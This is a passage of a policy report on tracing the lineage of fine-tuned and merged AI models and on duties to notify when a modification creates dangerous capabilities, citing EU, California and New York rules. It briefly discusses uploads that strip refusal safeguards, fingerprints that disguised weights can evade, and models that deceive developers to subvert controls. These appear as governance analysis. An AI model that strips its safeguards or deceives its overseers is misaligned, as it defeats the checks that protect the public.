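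Each modification makes a complete record of a model's descent less likely. If each modifier independently had an 80% chance of naming the parent model, a model three modifications from the original would have a complete record only 51% of the time (0.8³).

Researchers can fill some gaps by examining the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative stays numerically close to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads samples from the same positions in two models and compares them in several ways. One is cosine similarity,

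similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|),

where x and y are the lists of sampled weights. The result is near 1 for close relatives and near 0 for unrelated models. A compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needs about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In a test on 15 real models, it correctly identified all 13 parents that were among its candidates and made no false matches.

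The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. If someone averages two models, then at every sampled position

y = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, and so y − x₂ = α(x₁ − x₂).

The parent models are often nearly identical, so the tool uses the differences between them to find the mixing proportions, α, that fit best. For one real merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values. An investigator could use such estimates to identify which original developers to contact, but a model that supplied 30% of the weights isn't necessarily responsible for 30% of the harm.

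The tool can't detect distillation, since the two models need not share any weights, and some deliberate alterations defeat fingerprints of this kind. Reconstructing a whole family is also harder than matching two models. On the same five family trees, the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) found the original ancestor in 22 of 25 trials in its training setting, but in only 15 of 25 in its held-out setting. Random guessing would have found it about 14% of the time.

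Statistical matches between models can also lead to disputes that the matches alone don't resolve. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. A model host or a government institute could carry out such independent checks.

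### One step back, one step forward

EU law requires food businesses to keep records of descent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), each business must be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies, and must give authorities this information on demand. The European Commission's *Safety requirements* calls this principle "one step back-one step forward". Shops don't have to record the consumers who buy from them.

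An authority can trace contaminated flour from the baker to the miller to the farm, and then forward to everyone else who received the flour, without any business needing to know the whole chain. This approach suits AI supply chains, where each party can usually see only the parties directly before and after it. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require modifiers to record the original model and how they changed it, so that an investigator could trace a major incident back to the original model.

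Tracing a model back to its supplier is easy, because the hospital knows which file it downloaded and could record the exact version in a minute. Tracing a model forward to its recipients is much harder. For food of animal origin, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 931/2011* (2011) calls for the names and addresses of both supplier and recipient, whereas a developer that publishes weights may have only a download count. A host could require people to identify themselves before downloading, but that would end anonymous access for researchers and hobbyists, and anyone who had the file could still pass it on.

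A host could instead leave downloaders unrecorded and require anyone who uploads a modified model to name the model it was based on. The host could then use these declarations to list every declared derivative of a given model.

This would cover the derivatives that the public can obtain, which are the most worrying. Makers of private derivatives like the hospital's would not be covered and would have to watch the original model's page for warnings. The arrangement also would not allow recalls like those food companies carry out.

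### Case B and the undeclared parent

The uploader in Case B has reasons to leave out the parent's name. If the name is missing, the original developer will find it harder to invoke its licence, and the host won't know which model to compare the upload with. Yet most people who publish such models seem to name the parent, perhaps because a famous name attracts downloads. Of the 12,360 uploads that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards, only 777 (6%) had an unknown base model. But 10a Labs found these uploads mainly by searching for telltale keywords, so it would have missed people who disguised what they were uploading.

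If the uploader names the parent model, the host can check the licence and find related copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a host that followed the links could quickly label or remove a large share of them, though copies elsewhere would remain.

If the uploader leaves the parent model field blank or names a false parent, the host could check the weights to identify the real one. The number of models on Hugging Face grew by about 2,200 a day between late February and late October 2026. If each check took two minutes, about three computers running continuously could keep up, though larger models would take longer. Removing refusals changes the weights so little that the parent should be easy to recognise, unless the uploader also disguised the weights. The check wouldn't reveal who the uploader was.

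False accusations are a bigger worry than cost. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches when they compared real models with models that were not their parents, but they made only 107 such comparisons. The true error rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean many false matches a day on a site this large. A host should therefore ask the uploader for an explanation before acting on a match. It can act sooner on a failed refusal test, which shows that the model answers dangerous requests, whatever its parent was.

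## Duties to notify when a modified model gains a dangerous capability

An investigator who knows which earlier models a model was built from can work out whom to contact about a problem, but someone must first report the problem. A notification duty specifies who must report, to whom, what triggers the report, how soon it is due, and what the recipient must then do.

Lawmakers tend to neglect the last of these. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a state office must review developers' reports and may pass them on, but the reporting rules don't require it to respond. The biology company in Case C could report a dangerous model to an office like that and never learn whether it could safely keep selling access.

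### Capabilities, incidents and flaws

People use "reporting" for three kinds of notice. A capability notice describes something a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. The company in Case C would send one if it learned that its model had failed the private biology test. An incident report describes harm that has happened or nearly happened. A flaw report describes a weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as refusals that disappear after training on clinical notes.

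Each notice should go to someone who can act on it. If a refusal test showed that the model in Case A had failed, the hospital should tell the original developer, who could warn other hospitals. A government office could do little about the failure, and a few weeks' delay would probably do no harm. Reports of a dangerous capability should go to an authority with secret tests and biological expertise, and reports of a threat to someone's life should go to the police.

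Capability notices are the only ones aimed squarely at Case C, and they are the rarest in law. Most existing rules are about incidents.

### Telling the original developer or the host

The EU's AI Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original developer anything, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick reads the Commission's guidelines as implying that the original developer stays responsible for compliance when a modification is too small to create a new model. The original developer may therefore have to answer for changes that modifiers don't have to tell it about.

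Orrick suggests filling the gap by contract. The developer could require customers to report modifications promptly, allow audits, and repay any fine that their breach of contract causes. That could work for a paid interface. This is less certain to work for open weights, because a developer that adds conditions to its licence may lose the Act's exemption for open-source models. The Commission permits "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage", but a duty to report doesn't restrict usage, and nobody has yet settled whether it would qualify.

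Williams and colleagues propose that a law could require modifiers to monitor, record and report safety incidents to the original developer, an authority or both, but they don't suggest a deadline. Their example covers only incidents, so the company in Case C would have nothing to report until something went wrong. Their registration idea would help more, since a modifier would have to register when it planned to change a model above some compute threshold.

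None of these rules or proposals requires modifiers to notify the host, although the host can act fastest. The host could add questions to its upload form asking whether the uploader had trained the model in a field such as biology or hacking, and whether the model had failed any safety test. The uploader in Case B would leave the form blank or lie, so the host or a member of the public would have to report models like that one. NIST advises hosts to set up systems for monitoring and reporting evidence of misuse, and users to report misuse and model flaws.

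### Telling the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission before any harm occurs if their model meets the condition for systemic risk. A model meets this condition if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that it will. When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

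The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets the condition, so a developer can know that it must notify without testing the model. Developers plan large training runs and set aside the computing power in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation.

A similar trigger would be useful for modifiers, but this one misses the change that matters in Case C because the original training and the company's modification together took about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The rule also binds only providers, and few modifiers count as providers. According to Orrick, a modifier who turns a model with systemic risk into a new model must also notify the Commission. The Commission can designate a model that nobody has told it about, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone else has to spot the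 model first.

Incident reports come under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that has signed it must send the AI Office an initial report within a period that depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

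The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The report must describe the chain of events and what the company recommends the authorities do. The company must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The code covers indirect involvement in harm, so an original developer might have to report harm done with someone else's derivative of its model. To learn of such cases, signatories must look through police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell modifiers about any direct channels for reporting to signatories or the authorities, but modifiers have no duty to use them.

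Another part of the code comes closer to requiring notice of a new capability. A signatory must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risk. Examples include a material change in capability through further training and a near miss, meaning a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The signatory should finish the update within a reasonable time, and must normally give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

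If a modifier told a signatory that fine-tuning had made its model dangerous, the signatory might have to tell the AI Office, even though the modifier had no such duty. This is a useful way for the AI Office to find out, but the modifier is free not to tell the signatory.

### Telling California and New York

SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

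New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

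Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* show. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
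- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can happen before anyone gets hurt. Even the 24-hour rule usually applies only after a first injury, because a critical safety incident must occur before it can pose an imminent risk. Modifying openly released weights as their licence allows is also presumably not "unauthorised".

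Lawmakers have considered wider definitions. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the New York law that would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. An earlier text of *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that is not yet law, counted unauthorised modification of weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody was hurt. Wider definitions give earlier warning, but developers would also file more reports that turned out not to matter.

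Neither state's law applies to the company in Case C, because it used far less than the 10²⁶ FLOP required to count as a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host other people's models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers in New York. Anyone may report an incident to either state's office as a member of the public, but the offices don't have to review those reports.

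An original developer might still have to report an incident involving a derivative of its model. Under Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the first version of the RAISE Act, a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of what it knew, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting section of the amended act doesn't repeat this allowance, but it is sensible, since a developer that can't see a modifier's training data can still report which of its models was involved.

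### Telling modifiers

The original developer also needs to warn modifiers, as both Williams and colleagues and NIST recommend. With a paid interface, the developer can simply email every customer who has fine-tuned the model. With open weights, it can reach only the modifiers it knows about. It could post a warning on the model's page, and the host could forward it to everyone who had declared a derivative of that model. A mailing list offered at download could reach some of the others, such as the hospital.

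### Reporting flaws

Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders who find security holes. The finder tells the company privately, the company repairs the hole, and the finder then publishes the finding. Several recent proposals adapt this procedure to AI.

NIST recommends that developers publish a policy explaining how to report model flaws and how the developer will respond. It also recommends a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the policy. The European code forbids signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, unless, for example, publishing them would materially increase the risk.

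*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected developer. The centre would be especially useful for modified models, because a flaw in an original model may exist in thousands of derivatives, and the person who finds it can't contact all their makers.

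Modifiers would make good flaw reporters, since they discover how a model behaves after training that its developer never tried. But a modifier may worry that a report would reveal a breach of the licence. A safe harbour written for "researchers" might not clearly protect a hospital that has modified a model, so a developer that wants such reports should state in its policy that modifiers are covered.

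The table compares these rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does it reach modifiers? | Before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Provider to Commission | Model meets the systemic-risk condition, or will | Two weeks | Only those who count as providers | Yes |
| European code, incidents | Signatory to AI Office | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Only those who sign as providers | No |
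| European code, updated report | Signatory to AI Office | Reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Reasonable time, then five business days | Only those who sign as providers | Yes |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer to California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Hardly any | Rarely |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer to New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Hardly any | Rarely |
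| Williams and colleagues' proposals | Modifier to original developer or authority | Planned modification; incident | None | Yes | Registration only |
| NIST's draft | Outsiders to developers; developers to incident databases and each other | Model flaw; verified misuse | None | As voluntary advice | Flaw reports only |

No row combines a binding duty on ordinary modifiers with a trigger that comes before harm. That is the combination Case C needs.

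### The incentive not to test

A modifier who never tests its model has no capability to report. A duty to report bad results could therefore make modifiers test less. Let p be the chance that a test finds something reportable, V the value to the modifier of finding it (by avoiding a lawsuit, for example), L what a report would cost it in delays and lost sales, and T the price of the test. Testing pays only if

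pV > T + pL.

Suppose p is 5%, V is $1 million and T is $20,000. Without a duty to report, L is zero, and the company tests because the expected benefit of $50,000 exceeds the $20,000 cost. If a report would cost the company $700,000, the expected cost of testing rises to $55,000, and the company is better off not testing.

Under the same formula, if the authority answered quickly enough to reduce L to $500,000, the right-hand side would fall to $45,000 and the company would again choose to test. Subsidizing half the price of the test would have the same effect. A government could also require the test for training in listed fields and require the company to report the result, good or bad. The authority could then tell from a missing result that the company hadn't tested, but only if it knew the company existed.

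Another remedy is a trigger that doesn't depend on a dangerous-capability evaluation. The trigger could be the use of specialised biology data, which a company knows about before training, or scores on ordinary biology benchmarks, which it will check anyway because it wants to sell the model. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would also help, since it would cover a modifier that saw its scores jump and carefully avoided drawing a conclusion, though not one that never looked at its scores.

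Safe harbours can also reduce the legal risk of reporting. Under the European code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A safe harbour for modifiers could go further and rule out penalties for accidentally creating a dangerous capability, provided the modifier reported it on time and kept the weights private. It shouldn't protect someone who reported the capability and then published the model.

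### What a notice tells an attacker

A public notice that a certain open model becomes dangerous after training on a certain kind of laboratory data would help attackers reproduce the capability. Anyone could still download the original model, and attackers would no longer have to work out which model and data to use.

This is a good reason to use confidential channels. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They plan to publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. NIST also advises organisations to weigh the benefits of openness when they decide who should receive sensitive details and how much to disclose.

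In ordinary software, delaying the disclosure of a flaw gives the company time to send out a repair. With an open model, a delay of 30 business days might achieve very little, because an attacker will keep the old version even if the developer issues a safer one. Some details may have to stay secret for as long as the old weights remain useful.

But modifiers can't act on a warning they never receive, and an annual summary would reach the hospital far too late. The solution is to tell modifiers what to do without revealing how the model gained the dangerous capability. For example, "Repeat your refusal tests after any fine-tuning" tells the hospital what it needs to know without giving an attacker new information. For the biology model, the public notice could state that the original safety case no longer covers training on specialised laboratory data, while only the authority and the original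 developer would receive the test results and the details of the data. Even that notice gives an attacker a hint, but warning other biology companies seems worth the risk.

### When nobody can recall the weights

It is fair to ask what the original developer is supposed to do with a notice about a model it can't withdraw.

If the modified model is on a public host, the host can remove it. If people download it 500 times a day and the host acts as soon as it gets a report, a report after one day would leave 500 copies in circulation, one after 72 hours would leave 1,500, and one after 15 days would leave 7,500. Removal would stop casual users from finding the model, but people who already have it could still use it.

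Notification can also improve defences outside the model. NIST suggests that developers work with security professionals to fix vulnerable infrastructure, and with scientists to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A government that knew what a biology model could do would know which orders to examine more closely. The original developer could leave a larger margin of safety in its next release.

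These benefits are much smaller than those of notice before publication, when the modifier can still keep the weights private. For severe risks, a notification duty triggered by a published model or an injury comes too late to fulfill most of its purpose.

### Suspicious purchases of explosives precursors

Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 covers explosives precursors, which are chemicals such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide that people can use to make bombs. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction or attempted transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if they have no proof of danger. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, won't show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The seller may refuse the sale, but still has to report it.

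The seller doesn't have to test the chemicals or prove that the customer is planning an attack. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an interface is in a similar position, because it can see the customer and the training data. Williams and colleagues suggest that a law could require such a developer to report prohibited modifications to the regulator, as well as or instead of cutting off the customer's access.

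The comparison is weaker for open weights. A host can see that someone downloaded a model but not what they do with it next, and a company that rents out processors may know who its customer is without knowing what they are training. The company in Case C would also have to report itself, which a buyer of chemicals doesn't have to do.

Chemicals are also easier to list. The regulation names the substances and sets concentration limits for the most dangerous ones, but there is no agreed list of dangerous biology data. A vague trigger could produce more reports than the authority can handle. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 modifiers have a dangerous model, and the warning signs appear in 90% of the dangerous models but also in 2% of the harmless ones. The authority would receive 90 reports about dangerous models and 1,998 about harmless ones, so only about 4% would be worth pursuing. It would do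 better to limit the duty to a few fields and have a quick second test ready to screen the reports.

### Case C from first suspicion to response

No existing law would require the company in Case C to notify anyone. A duty designed for modifiers might work as follows, with illustrative deadlines.

When training ends on day 0, the model's scores on ordinary biology benchmarks have risen sharply. The company also trained it on unpublished laboratory records, which the original safety case doesn't cover. Together these facts are grounds for suspicion, though neither proves that the model is dangerous. The company puts off any plan to publish the weights. Within 72 hours it confidentially tells a government institute which model it started from, what kind of data it used and who has access. It also asks the original developer whether anyone else has seen a similar gain.

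The institute has ten days to reply. It agrees to run its private test, and the result on day 20 is 63, above the limit of 60. The company must now send the result to the original developer within 24 hours, because anyone with similar records could start from the same public weights. When the developer fine-tuned its own model on biology before release, the model scored only 52, and the developer left a margin of 5. The company's result is 11 points higher, which exceeds that margin.

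The original developer can't withdraw those weights. It can change its documentation, warn the modifiers it knows about and ask hosts to look closely at other biology derivatives. It can also set the margin for its next model to allow for a gap of at least 11 points.

The institute must also tell the company, by a fixed date, whether customer checks and filters are enough for the company to keep selling access to laboratories. If the institute misses the date, the company could keep selling restricted access but still couldn't publish the model. Without a default like this, a company that reported promptly might wait for months while a competitor that didn't report took its customers.

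If a customer tries to use the model for a weapon, the company should cut off access and report the attempt to the police at once, whatever stage the testing has reached.

If the company had instead published the weights on day 0 and tested them afterwards, people would have downloaded them 10,000 times by day 20, at 500 downloads a day. The host could delete its own copy, and DNA suppliers could screen their orders more carefully, but neither could get the downloaded copies back.
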